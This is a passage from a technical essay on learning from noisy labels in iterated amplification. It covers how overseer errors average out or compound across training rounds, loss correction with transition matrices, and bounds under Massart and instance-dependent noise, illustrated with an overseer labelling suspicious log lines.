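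For a million candidate models, a target failure rate of 5 per cent and 99 per cent confidence, the bound is about 15,300 clean examples. It rises to 42,500 at a noise rate of 20 per cent and 1.5 million at 45 per cent. The multiplier depends only on η:

| Noise rate η | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed, relative to clean labels | 1 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 25 | 100 | 2,500 |

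With iterated amplification, a developer can often generate the extra labels needed to offset noise. Once H′ has learned to imitate the overseer, producing more labels takes only computation, and about three times as many will make up for a noise rate of 20 per cent.

The learner does not need to know η in advance because, with enough data, the rate at which the best-fitting model disagrees with the labels is an estimate of η. Angluin and Laird's procedure starts with 1/4 as an upper bound on η and checks it against the lowest disagreement rate found. If the bound is too low, the procedure tries 3/8, then 7/16, and so on toward one half. This method works only for random noise. If the overseer always labels disguised attacks as harmless, a model can match those labels perfectly, and the estimate of η will be too low.

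Finding the model that disagrees with the fewest labels can be much harder than collecting the examples. Angluin and Laird showed that this search is computationally intractable in general, even when each rule is only a list of features that must all be present. They also gave an efficient method for one broad family of logical rules. Later researchers adapted many other efficient algorithms to reach arbitrarily high accuracy at any random noise rate bounded below one half, according to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025).

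### Models that are too simple

Even with unlimited data, some standard training methods fail to find the best classifier. Van Rooyen and colleagues illustrate this with a construction by Long and Servedio. The data are three points in a plane, all with the same true label, and the model is a straight line through the origin. Van Rooyen's group trained it with the hinge loss, a common training objective that penalizes an example more the farther it lies on the wrong side of the line. They ran 125 trials with 800 training examples each.

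The model was less accurate than its labels at every noise rate tested from 10 to 40 per cent. It made no errors without noise, but it was wrong on an average of 15 per cent of test examples at a noise rate of 10 per cent, and 42 per cent at a noise rate of 40 per cent. A few wrong labels far from the line separating the classes carry such large penalties that they can pull the line to the wrong place.

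When van Rooyen and colleagues changed the objective to reward examples far on the correct side as much as it penalized those equally far on the wrong side, the errors disappeared at noise rates up to 40 per cent. A strong penalty on large weights has much the same effect. Alternatively, a developer can use a model flexible enough to represent the best classifier, though this takes more data. Large neural networks are that flexible, so the straight-line example applies mainly to small models and simple classifiers built on top of larger ones.

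### More than two possible answers

With K possible answers, the right label can be in a small minority and still win the vote. Under symmetric noise, the right label is the commonest as long as 1 − η is greater than η/(K − 1), which means that

η < (K − 1)/K

If an overseer's wrong answers are random, the right answer remains the most common label as long as the error rate is below 50 per cent for two possible answers, 90 per cent for ten and 98.4 per cent for the 64 items of the permutation task. For example, if the overseer gave random wrong answers to 90 per cent of permutation questions, the right item would still appear 10 per cent of the time, and each wrong item only 1.4 per cent.

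*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that some neural networks can reach this limit without any correction for noise. The proof covers networks whose estimates of the label probabilities converge to the true values as the data grow. Symmetric noise leaves those probabilities in the same order, so the network's top answer is eventually the best one. The theorem does not specify how much data this takes. In tests on two ten-class image datasets, accuracy fell only slowly until the noise rate approached 90 per cent.

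The limit drops if the wrong answers are concentrated. When Priebe and colleagues gave all the wrong labels for each class to a single other class, the limit fell to 50 per cent, as if there were only two answers. An overseer who halves exponents but sometimes forgets the extra step for odd ones makes this kind of mistake, because each slip on a given question produces the same wrong item. If the error rate also varies with the true answer, the most common label may be wrong for some classes, and the developer has to correct for the pattern.

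### Experiments with mostly wrong labels

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, gave an early demonstration of how much label noise can be averaged out. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images, added α randomly labelled images for each one, and measured accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

| Image set | Random labels per clean label | Best network | Accuracy |
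|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 4-layer convolutional | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 10 | 101-layer residual | 85% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 5 | 18-layer residual | 70% (right answer among top five guesses) |

In the noisiest MNIST run, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 expected by chance. The noise rate was therefore about 89 per cent, just under the 90 per cent limit for ten classes. Simpler networks were less accurate. A perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached only about 40 per cent accuracy on the same data.

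To reach 90 per cent accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when α was 10 and about 10,000 when α was 50. Including the random labels, the training set grew from 22,000 to 510,000 examples, a factor of 23. The theory of random noise predicts a similar increase. Only a share 1/(1 + α) of the labels carries any information, and if this share replaces 1 − 2η, the number of labels should grow by a factor of (51/11)², or about 21.5.

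Rolnick and colleagues attribute the result to averaging. After each batch of examples, a network adjusts its weights by the average of the changes computed from each example. The changes from random labels mostly cancel out, while those from correct labels add up. Consistent with this, larger batches made training more robust to label noise. When the researchers simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy did not fall at all as the noise increased.

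With 20 random labels for each clean one, a digit has the right label about 14 per cent of the time and each wrong label 9.5 per cent. The researchers then made some wrong labels more common than others, for example by favouring the digits that a network most often confuses. Accuracy stayed close to the level for uniform noise until the most common wrong label was about as likely as the right one.

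The noisy examples were mostly repeats of the same images, so the network saw each image many times with different labels and could have learned the most common label for each image separately. In iterated amplification, a question usually gets only one label. Rolnick and colleagues also tried using new images for the noisy examples on part of MNIST, and the results were essentially the same. The network was evidently averaging across similar images, as distillation would need to do.

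In all these experiments, the noise depended at most on an image's true class, not on the particular image, and nobody chose wrong labels to do harm. The researchers picked the best learning rate separately for each noise level. For a fixed number of examples, clean labels always gave better results than noisy ones.

### Memorising wrong labels

Averaging fails if the model learns each label separately. A model that fits its training data perfectly repeats every mistake in the labels, so on the training questions it is wrong exactly as often as the overseer. Large networks can do this. Priebe et al. cite Zhang et al. and Arpit et al., who found that networks can memorise arbitrary wrong labels and may then do badly on new examples.

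However, networks tend to learn the general pattern before the exceptions. Priebe and colleagues describe research from 2020 in which Liu and colleagues found that correctly labelled examples dominate the early weight changes and move the network toward the right answers. The wrong labels dominate later, probably because the network already fits most of the correct labels by then, so the wrong ones produce the largest remaining changes.

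A developer can use this order by stopping training early. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak proved that early stopping protects a network with one hidden layer from wrong labels if the noise rate is below roughly 1/(4(K − 1)), where K is the number of possible answers. The limit is 25 per cent for two answers and 2.8 per cent for ten. It appears to be very conservative, since the networks in Priebe and colleagues' tests withstood far more noise.

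If the label noise is symmetric, the developer can decide when to stop training without clean labels, by setting aside some of the overseer's labels and stopping when the model agrees with them most often. Symmetric noise preserves the models' ranking by accuracy, so with enough held-out labels the version that agrees most is also the most accurate. This fails if the overseer makes the same errors in the training and held-out labels, because a model then gains agreement by learning those errors.

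Priebe and colleagues' result that some networks need no correction need not conflict with the evidence on memorisation. Their theorem covers networks with more parameters than training examples, but for those networks the proof relies on a particular training setup, including the number of training steps. It does not imply that a developer can safely train any large network until it fits every label.

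### An overseer with deliberate failures

Richard Möhn set out to look for the same effect in iterated amplification itself. *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes his plan, which Christiano funded, to put failures into the overseer of the 2018 system and measure how they changed the overall failure rate. He also planned to adapt the system to reinforcement learning. He wanted to find out whether iterated amplification needs explicit reliability amplification, in which several copies of a model work together so that the group fails less often than one copy.

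In 2020, Möhn ran the first experiments on a very small version of the system. The trained model became more reliable than its overseer, so training had removed more mistakes than it added. The overseer here was the whole amplified system, including the model's own copies.

Möhn made only modest claims about this encouraging result. The tasks were easy, the datasets small and the training runs short, so mistakes were quick to find and fix, but the experiments revealed little about larger systems. The other experiments either confirmed how the code behaved or were useless because Möhn had set them up incorrectly. The result shows that distillation can improve on an unreliable overseer in this kind of system, but not how large the improvement would be on harder tasks or over many rounds.

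It also appears to contradict the 2018 experiments, in which X was always less accurate than the amplified system. Christiano and colleagues attributed that gap to X learning to imitate the system. The results probably differ because the labels contained different kinds of mistakes. The 2018 overseer was a program that made no mistakes, so training had few random mistakes to remove, while X still made errors of imitation. X also lagged behind the amplified system because the system kept improving.

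A model is more accurate than its overseer when training removes more random error than imitation adds. Suppose 5 per cent of an overseer's labels contain random slips, another 1 per cent contain systematic errors, and the model adds imitation errors on 2 per cent of questions. If training averages out the slips, the model fails on about 3 per cent of questions and the overseer on 6 per cent. Without the slips, the model would still fail on about 3 per cent but the overseer on only 1 per cent, so the model would be less accurate.

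Overtaking the overseer in one round does not guarantee that failures shrink over many. If a share s of the label noise survives distillation, and imitation adds no errors of its own, the failure rate follows

pₜ₊₁ ≈ s(q + mpₜ)

where q is again the overseer's own error rate and m the number of subquestions. The failure rate settles at a low level only if sm is below 1. With ten subquestions, distillation would have to remove more than nine tenths of the label noise in every round. It may well remove the overseer's slips, but wrong subanswers come from X, and X tends to repeat its mistakes on similar subquestions. If training removed every slip and passed on every wrong subanswer, p would still grow about tenfold per round.

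### When mistakes average out

For a trained model to be more accurate than its labels, the mistakes in those labels must be independent across similar questions. Independence between repeated answers to the same question is neither necessary nor sufficient. In *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, Angluin and Slonim distinguish a teacher who might answer correctly the next time from one who will never know the answer, however often the learner asks. In their model, chance permanently decides which questions the teacher cannot answer. The learner can still work out a type of logical formula exactly, even when the teacher is silent on half the questions, by asking about closely related examples. Their teacher mostly leaves gaps rather than giving wrong answers, which is a milder problem, but the same principle applies to distillation. An overseer's permanent mistakes can average out if they fall at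 random among similar questions, but not if the overseer gets a whole group of similar questions wrong.

The data must also contain enough examples of each kind of question, not just many examples overall. Suppose each label has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, and one kind of attack appears only three times in a million log lines. If the model has only those three labels to learn from, a majority vote among them is wrong 10.4 per cent of the time, while the model's answers on common lines may be almost perfect. Random noise therefore persists longest on rare questions. If the overseer later asks one of them as a subquestion, the model's failure rate on it could be far above average.

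Finally, both X and H′ must avoid memorising mistakes in their training data. H′ becomes a more reliable overseer than H if it averages out H's slips, but it learns from relatively few of H's decisions, so it may have little to average over. If it memorises a slip, it repeats the mistake whenever the same situation arises. The random error then becomes a systematic one in X's training labels, and generating more labels with H′ will not remove it.

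## Can a known pattern of mistakes be corrected during training?

More labels do not cure an overseer's bias toward one answer. However, if developers know how strong the bias is, they can change the training objective to allow for it, which is called loss correction. Take the overseer who passes 20 per cent of suspicious log lines as harmless but flags only 5 per cent of harmless ones, so η₊ = 0.20 and η₋ = 0.05. As before, let u(x) be the probability that line x is truly suspicious and ū(x) the probability that its label reads "suspicious". Some flags are correct and others are false alarms, so

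ū(x) = (1 − η₊)u(x) + η₋(1 − u(x)) = η₋ + (1 − η₊ − η₋)u(x)

The best classifier flags a line when u(x) is above 1/2. At that point, ū(x) equals

(1 − η₊ + η₋)/2

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) proves that this is the right threshold for the noisy labels. The threshold is 0.425 for this overseer. It is 1/2 when the two error rates are equal, which is why symmetric noise does no harm.

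Suppose 1,000 log lines look alike and 550 of them come from attacks. The overseer flags about 46 per cent of them. An uncorrected model learns that "harmless" is the more common label, so it passes all 1,000 lines and is wrong on 550. With the threshold at 0.425, the model flags them all and is wrong on 450, which is the fewest errors possible when nobody can tell the lines apart.

This overseer's bias affects only ambiguous lines, those with u(x) between 0.5 and 0.6. The overseer flags obvious attacks 80 per cent of the time and obviously harmless lines 5 per cent of the time, so either threshold separates them. The bias does much more damage if one error rate exceeds one half. If the overseer misses 60 per cent of attacks, it flags even the most obvious ones only 40 per cent of the time, and an uncorrected model learns to pass every attack. This happens even though the overall noise rate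 is only 10.5 per cent if one line in ten is an attack. The correct threshold, 0.225, separates attacks from harmless lines perfectly.

Class-conditional noise preserves the ranking of questions from least to most suspicious. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) points out that a developer can therefore learn the ranking directly from noisy labels and then only needs to find the threshold. Natarajan and colleagues show that weighting the training examples has the same effect. Here, an error on a flagged line would count 0.575 and an error on a passed line 0.425. Flags get more weight because, on a line that is equally likely to be suspicious or harmless, a flag is right 94 per cent of the time and a pass only 83 per cent. More than a third of this overseer's flags were false alarms in the earlier example, but most of those fell on lines that were clearly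 harmless.

### Correcting the loss

A loss ℓ(t, y) is the penalty for making prediction t when the label is y. Natarajan and colleagues replace it with a corrected loss whose average over the noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on the true label. For a line labelled suspicious (+) or harmless (−), the corrected losses are

ℓ̃(t, +) = [(1 − η₋)ℓ(t, +) − η₊ℓ(t, −)] / (1 − η₊ − η₋)

ℓ̃(t, −) = [(1 − η₊)ℓ(t, −) − η₋ℓ(t, +)] / (1 − η₊ − η₋)

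The method requires η₊ + η₋ to be below 1, since at exactly 1 the denominator is zero.

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extended this to any number of answers. Its backward correction multiplies the list of losses, one for each possible label, by the inverse of the transition matrix T. With two answers, this gives the formulas above. Its forward correction changes the model's prediction instead of the losses. It multiplies the model's probabilities by T to get the probability of each label the overseer could write, then compares those probabilities with the actual label.

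Suppose the model gives a line a 90 per cent chance of being suspicious, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the label. The backward loss for a flag is (0.95 × 0.105 − 0.20 × 2.303)/0.75 = −0.48. The predicted chance of a flag is 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.725, so the forward loss is −ln 0.725 = 0.32.

| Label | Ordinary loss | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
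| Suspicious | 0.11 | −0.48 | 0.32 |
| Harmless | 2.30 | 2.45 | 1.29 |

If the line is truly suspicious, the overseer flags it 80 per cent of the time. The backward losses then average 0.8 × (−0.48) + 0.2 × 2.45, or about 0.11, which is the ordinary loss on the true label. The forward losses don't average to the ordinary loss, but with unlimited data, minimising them produces the same model as training on clean labels. Ordinary training on noisy labels would push the model's estimate for an obvious attack down to 80 per cent. Forward correction lets the estimate stay at 100 per cent because it accounts for the overseer mislabelling a fifth of attacks.

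Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections on images whose labels they had corrupted. In the hardest tests, they moved 60 per cent of the labels in the affected classes to one particular wrong class, so the wrong label was commoner than the right one. Averaging cannot succeed there, but forward correction with the true T almost restored the accuracy of clean training:

| Accuracy | Digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10, 14-layer network | CIFAR-100 |
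|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, no correction | 97.9% | 87.8% | 68.5% |
| Noisy labels, no correction | 53.0% | 57.6% | 17.1% |
| Backward, true T | 93.0% | 75.2% | 36.8% |
| Forward, true T | 97.3% | 84.5% | 68.4% |
| Forward, estimated T | 64.9% | 74.8% | 15.9% |

### Why inverting T adds variance

Backward correction is right on average, but individual corrected losses can be far from the true loss. If η₊ = 0.50 and η₋ = 0.45, the corrected loss is 11ℓ(t, +) − 10ℓ(t, −) for a flagged line and 10ℓ(t, −) − 9ℓ(t, +) for a passed line. These large values have opposite signs and cancel only over many examples. Correction multiplies the gap between the losses for the two labels by 1/(1 − η₊ − η₋), which is 20 here. The variance due to label noise therefore rises 400-fold, and so does the number of labels needed to average it out. With η₊ = 0.20 and η₋ = 0.05, the variance rises only 1.8-fold.

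The negative losses also let a flexible network that memorises a flagged line lower the corrected loss without limit by becoming more certain of the flag. Patrini and colleagues suspect that forward correction usually did better because it avoids inverting T, or because backward correction changes the loss in ways that make training harder. They suggest mixing T with the matrix for noise-free labels before inverting it, which corrects less but is more stable. *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) gives a related result for data with many features relative to the number of examples, where a classifier that used deliberately wrong noise rates was more accurate than the unbiased one with the true rates.

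### Estimating the transition matrix

Developers rarely know T, but they can estimate it from anchor points, which are examples whose true answer is certain. If a log line is certainly an attack, the probability that the overseer flags it is 1 − η₊. Patrini and colleagues train an uncorrected model on the noisy labels and find the example it most confidently assigns to each class. They then use the model's predicted probabilities for that example to estimate one row of T.

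In the last row of the table above, forward correction with the estimated T did slightly worse than no correction on CIFAR-100. Patrini and colleagues suggest that there were too few images per class, but the noise level alone would have made the search for anchors fail. They had relabelled 60 per cent of the beavers as dolphins and left only 40 per cent of the dolphins with the right label. Beavers were therefore the images most likely to be labelled "dolphin", so even a perfect model of the noisy labels would have picked a beaver as the anchor for dolphins. At 20 per cent noise, the estimated T gained less than one point over no correction, compared with almost five for the true T.

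*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) identifies another weakness of the anchor method, which depends on the model's probability at a single point. That probability is hard to learn when examples have many features. For a typical smoothness condition and ten features, halving the worst-case error can take about 4,000 times as much data. The paper's method selects a group of examples that nearly all carry the same label and counts the labels in the group. Halving the random part of the error then takes only four times as much data. In tests on letters and digits, the new method's error kept falling as the data grew, while the anchor method's levelled off.

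The group must still be nearly pure. If 5 per cent of the lines in a group of supposed attacks are harmless, the overseer flags about 76 per cent of the group instead of 80, and the estimate of η₊, the share of attacks it misses, rises from 0.20 to 0.24. De Juan and colleagues add that rare classes may be difficult, and attacks are usually rare.

Confident learning estimates T by counting probable mistakes. A model predicts the label of each example after training on the others. For each possible label, the developer sets a cut-off at the model's average confidence in that label among the examples that carry it. If a line is labelled "harmless" but the model's confidence in "suspicious" exceeds the cut-off for that label, the line counts as a suspicious one that the overseer passed. After rescaling, the counts fill in the table. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026)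 describes a similar approach, which trains a model on examples judged to be clean and treats its predictions as the true labels. Both approaches miss mistakes that the model has learned from the labels, such as the overseer's habit of passing disguised attacks.

An error in T matters most when it shifts the threshold. The threshold depends only on the difference between η₊ and η₋, so overestimating both by 0.1 leaves it unchanged, but overestimating η₊ alone by 0.1 lowers it by 0.05. Natarajan and colleagues tested their methods with noise rates that were wrong by up to 0.4, and average accuracy on six small datasets mostly stayed close to the accuracy with the true rates. The true rates were equal for the two classes, and if the researchers raised or lowered both equally, the threshold would not have moved.

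### Results with human labels

A single matrix describes human mistakes poorly. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid workers to relabel the CIFAR images and found that the chance of a mistake depended on the particular image as well as its class. They also found consistent gaps between how popular methods for learning from noisy labels performed on human noise and on artificial noise, and concluded that human mistakes pose challenges that artificial ones do not.

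More recent evidence is also discouraging. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on seven medical datasets, three of which had real labelling errors. For one of those three, community health workers had graded photographs of eyes and experts had supplied the correct grades. The two methods with the best average accuracy under real noise made training less sensitive to wrong labels, rather than estimating T.

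In other tests, Ma and colleagues used a trained model to generate mistakes that varied from image to image. On skin lesions with 20 per cent noise, an uncorrected network reached 80 per cent accuracy, while the two methods that estimate T reached 72 and 71 per cent. At 50 per cent noise, the uncorrected network reached 55 per cent, while the other two reached 18 and 38 per cent. This noise violates the assumption behind a single T, and the lesion types were very unevenly represented, so the tests do not show which problem did more harm.

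Methods that use a noise transition matrix T don't always perform best, even on the kinds of noise they are designed for. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) reports that a noise-resistant loss outperformed three of them on CIFAR images with symmetric and class-conditional noise. Correction with the true T can work extremely well, but estimated matrices have often given small gains or made results worse.

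### Reusing an old matrix

In iterated amplification, T changes from round to round as X learns. It can also change because the questions get bigger, even if X makes the same mistakes as before.

Suppose the round-one labels are for single log lines, and the developers correctly measure η₊ = 0.20 and η₋ = 0.05. In round two, the overseer judges twelve-line files by asking X about each line and flagging the file if X flags any line. Suppose also that X makes independent mistakes at the same rates as the round-one labels.

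A clean file goes unflagged only if X passes all twelve lines, which happens with probability 0.95¹² = 0.54, so the new η₋ is 0.46. The overseer misses a file with one attack only if X misses the attack and raises no false alarm on the other eleven lines, so the new η₊ is 0.20 × 0.95¹¹ = 0.11. The overseer has gone from too lenient in round one to too strict in round two.

| | Share of labels reading "suspicious" | No correction (threshold 0.5) | Round-one T (0.425) | Round-two T (0.67) |
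|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean file | 46% | Pass | Flag | Pass |
| File with one attack | 89% | Flag | Flag | Flag |

If the developers reuse the matrix from round one, the new model flags every clean file. If nine files in ten are clean, it is wrong on 90 per cent of all files, whereas an uncorrected model with enough data would be right every time. But with fourteen lines per file, clean files get a flag 51 per cent of the time, and the uncorrected model also flags everything. A model trained with the correct matrix can still separate the two kinds of file.

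The damage would carry over into round three. If the overseer relies on a model that flags every file, the overseer will give clean and dangerous files the same label. Then η₊ = 0 and η₋ = 1, their sum is 1, and no correction can recover the truth from the labels.

Developers can sometimes detect an outdated matrix T without knowing any true answers. Under the round-one matrix, no group of questions should have a flag rate below 5 per cent or above 80 per cent, apart from chance variation, so a rate of 89 per cent shows the matrix is wrong. This check can miss a rise in both error rates, because the flag rates then stay inside the old range.

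Waiting until the last round to correct everything at once would greatly increase the variance. Suppose each round's overseer passed on the previous model's answers with the same error rates as in round one, and each model copied its overseer's labels, mistakes included. The matrix for the whole process would be T raised to the power of the number of rounds. The quantity 1 − η₊ − η₋ would fall from 0.75 after one round to 0.24 after five and 0.06 after ten. Inverting the matrix would then multiply the variance by about 18 after five rounds and by more than 300 after ten.

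Re-estimating T each round has its own risk if the estimate comes from the model's own predictions. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Dataset Distillers Are Good Label Denoisers In the Wild* of a vicious cycle in ordinary noisy-label training, in which a poor first estimate leads to bad relabelling, which distorts the next estimate. In iterated amplification, the distorted labels also train the next round's helpers.

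### What a trusted set buys

Developers can break this cycle with a set of questions that have reliable answers, because they can compare the overseer's labels with those answers and count the errors. With 400 known attacks, they could estimate an η₊ of 0.20 with a standard error of 2 percentage points. If a tenth of lines are attacks, they would have to check about 4,000 random lines to find that many. They would also need a new set for each round's questions. Tasks with more possible answers require more data, because there are more error rates to estimate. A full matrix for the 64 items of the permutation task has 4,032 separate error probabilities.

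Trusted answers may be more useful as training data than for measuring T. Patrini and colleagues used a set of clothing photographs with a million noisy labels and 50,000 clean ones, and estimated T using the clean labels. When they trained on the noisy labels, forward correction raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.8 per cent. Training on the 50,000 clean labels alone gave 75.2 per cent. The best result, 80.4 per cent, came from training on the noisy labels with forward correction and then on the clean ones.

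When the trusted set is smaller, how developers use it also matters. *Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation* (2021) compares methods that had 1,000 clean images as well as the human labels for CIFAR-100. A method that uses the clean images to estimate T reached 54.7 per cent accuracy. Another method, which uses them to learn how much weight to give each noisy example, reached 61.1 per cent.

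A trusted set can also train a separate helper model. In *Learning from Noisy Labels with Distillation*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) blend such a helper's predictions with the noisy labels. If the two sources have independent errors, with average squared errors of 0.2 and 0.3, the best blend has an average squared error of 0.2 × 0.3/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.12. This gain depends on the errors being independent. Li and colleagues point out that blending in the model's own earlier predictions helps much less, because those predictions came from the same noisy labels. A developer who used the previous round's X as the helper would have the same problem.

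Trusted answers are hard to get in iterated amplification because the method is meant for questions that people cannot answer or check. Developers can build some questions around a known answer, for example by planting an attack in a network and asking the overseer to find it. But they can plant only attacks they have thought of, and the overseer may miss other attacks more often. A T estimated from planted attacks would then understate the overseer's errors.

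Developers could also measure errors on parts that people can still check and use them to calculate T for the whole, as in the twelve-line file example. That calculation assumed that mistakes were independent. If X's false alarms all fell in the same 5 per cent of clean files, the overseer would wrongly flag only 5 per cent of clean files, not 46 per cent. The same error rates on single lines can therefore produce very different matrices for whole files. To tell which matrix is right, developers would need the true answers for at least some whole files.

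## What if the overseer is reliably wrong about certain questions?

Two overseers can each mislabel a tenth of log lines but train models with very different error rates. A careless overseer mislabels lines at random, whatever they contain. A misinformed overseer always mistakes one kind of attack for a routine software update, and those attacks make up a tenth of the lines. With unlimited data and a flexible model, the careless overseer's mistakes average out and the model makes no errors. The misinformed overseer's model learns to label every attack of that kind as routine, so it is wrong on 10 per cent of lines.

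Now suppose that each answer in the next round combines ten of the model's answers, on independently drawn lines, and that one wrong subanswer makes the combined answer wrong. The careless overseer's model still causes no failures. With the misinformed overseer's model, about 65 per cent of the combined answers are wrong (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

If each model were tested against fresh labels from its own overseer, the flawed model would look better than the perfect one. It would agree with all of the misinformed overseer's labels, while the perfect model would disagree with 10 per cent of the careless overseer's.

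Let η(x) be the probability that the overseer mislabels question x. If there are two possible answers, the right label is the more common one whenever η(x) is below one half. A flexible model with enough data gives the more common label, so its failure rate is

p = the share of questions with η(x) > 1/2

With more than two answers, p is the share of questions on which some wrong answer is a likelier label than the right one. The overall noise rate is the average of η(x), and it says little about this share. All four overseers below have a noise rate of 10 per cent:

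| Where the overseer errs | Model's failure rate | Failure rate after combining ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| On every question, 10% of the time | 0% | 0% |
| On a quarter of questions, 40% of the time | 0% | 0% |
| On a sixth of questions, 60% of the time | 16.7% | 84% |
| On a tenth of questions, every time | 10% | 65% |

In the third row, the model is less accurate than its labels. The overseer labels 40 per cent of the difficult questions correctly, but the model learns the majority label and gets them all wrong. In the worst case, the overseer errs slightly more than half the time on almost 20 per cent of questions, and the model gets all of those questions wrong. This is the limit of 2η that Shin and colleagues proved.

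The rule assumes that the model can tell the difficult questions from the others. A model that cannot distinguish disguised attacks from ordinary ones gives both the same answer, which may be correct if the correct labels on ordinary attacks outnumber the wrong labels on disguised ones. A model that can distinguish them can learn to repeat the overseer's mistakes on disguised attacks, but measuring how often this happens requires experiments with strong models and weak supervisors.

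### When the overseer beats chance on every question

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that ordinary training can still find the best classifier if η(x) stays below one half everywhere and does not depend on the true answer. With u(x) and ū(x) again standing for the probabilities that line x is suspicious and that the overseer labels it so,

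ū(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2η(x))(u(x) − 1/2)

The noise moves ū(x) toward one half by a different amount on each line, but never past one half, so the more likely answer stays the same. Menon and colleagues also show that the model's true excess error is at most its excess error on the noisy labels divided by 1 − 2ηₘₐₓ, where ηₘₐₓ is the highest error rate on any question. If that rate is 0.49, the bound is 50 times the excess error on the noisy labels, even if the overseer labels nearly all other questions perfectly. A second bound in the paper is less sensitive to very noisy questions that rarely occur.

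This result applies only if both kinds of error matter equally. Suppose developers want to flag any line with more than a 10 per cent chance of being an attack, because a missed attack does more harm than a false alarm. The right threshold for ū(x) is also 10 per cent on lines the overseer never mislabels, but it rises to 34 per cent on lines the overseer mislabels 30 per cent of the time. To set the right thresholds, the developers would have to know η(x) for every line.

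Menon and colleagues tested a milder kind of systematic error on handwritten sixes and sevens. They flipped labels more often for digits that were easy to confuse, but never with a probability above one half. With 30 per cent of the labels flipped, the Isotron algorithm classified 96 per cent of test digits correctly. With 45 per cent flipped, it classified 81 per cent correctly, compared with 69 per cent for an ordinary linear model. The task was fairly easy because the researchers had first removed the digits closest to the boundary between the two classes.

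### Massart noise

Massart noise, for which ηₘₐₓ is below one half, is equivalent to letting an adversary choose whether to corrupt each label in a randomly chosen share ηₘₐₓ of the examples. A moderate number of examples contains enough information to identify an accurate rule, but finding it can take too much computation.

Most of the theory concerns halfspaces, rules that add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gave the first efficient algorithm with a useful guarantee for any distribution of questions. Until then, nobody knew an efficient way to reach even 49 per cent error under 1 per cent Massart noise.

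Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved that minimising a single convex loss, the usual way to train a linear model, can do almost no better than guessing. Training can correct for random noise because its average effect on each label is known, but the effect of Massart noise varies unpredictably. Their algorithm trains a linear model and keeps the model's answers only for questions far enough from the boundary, where they disagree with few labels. It then trains another model on the remaining questions, and so on.

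The algorithm's rate of disagreement with the labels is at most slightly above ηₘₐₓ, which can be far higher than the best possible rate. Suppose an overseer errs 20 per cent of the time on 1 per cent of questions and never errs on the rest, so ηₘₐₓ is 20 per cent. The true rule disagrees with only 0.2 per cent of the labels, but the guarantee allows the model to disagree with about 20 per cent, so about a fifth of its answers could be wrong.

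Better guarantees may be impossible without further assumptions. In *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Nasser and Tiegel (2022) proved that no efficient algorithm that uses only estimated averages over the data can guarantee an error below ηₘₐₓ, even when the great majority of examples have no noise. Many standard methods use only such averages. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) extends the limit, up to a constant factor, to every efficient algorithm, assuming that a standard cryptographic problem is hard.

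These results assume the least favourable arrangement of questions. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) notes that efficient algorithms can reach high accuracy when the questions are spread evenly over a sphere. Developers may therefore do much better in practice, but they cannot infer this from a low noise rate alone.

### When the wrong label is more common

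If the overseer is usually wrong about some questions, even unlimited computation does not help. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, define a quantity called relative signal strength, which compares how clearly the noisy labels and the true probabilities favour the best answer. With two possible answers, it is

(ū(x) − 1/2)/(u(x) − 1/2)

or zero if this ratio is negative. For a line that is certainly an attack, the signal strength is 0.8 if the overseer mislabels it 10 per cent of the time, 0.2 at 40 per cent, and zero at 60 per cent.

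Let ε be the share of questions with a signal strength no higher than some cut-off κ. For K possible answers and n examples, Zhu and colleagues prove that the worst-case excess error of any training method is at least

ε(K − 1)/K + a term proportional to 1/(κ√n)

Only the second term shrinks as the amount of data grows. Ordinary training that ignores the noise has an error of at most ε plus a term that shrinks at nearly the same rate as that second term. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for questions with two possible answers.

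For the misinformed overseer, ε is 10 per cent, so ordinary training leaves an error of 10 per cent. The lower bound is 5 per cent, because a learner that knew which questions had unreliable labels could guess on those and be right half the time. Without that knowledge, no training method can reliably do better than fitting the labels.

A low overall noise rate, η, does limit the damage. *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (Mazuelas and Álvarez, 2025) studies a form of boosting, which combines many simple rules into one classifier. Its error bound holds for any pattern of label noise, even if an adversary always flips the labels of chosen questions. With unlimited data and exact optimisation, the noise adds at most 2ηD to the error, where D is the total change in the weights on the simple rules. If η is 1 per cent and D is 1, the noise adds at most 2 per cent. But an error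 of 2 per cent grows to about 18 per cent if the next round combines ten independent answers and needs all of them to be right.

### Why the labels do not reveal the mistakes

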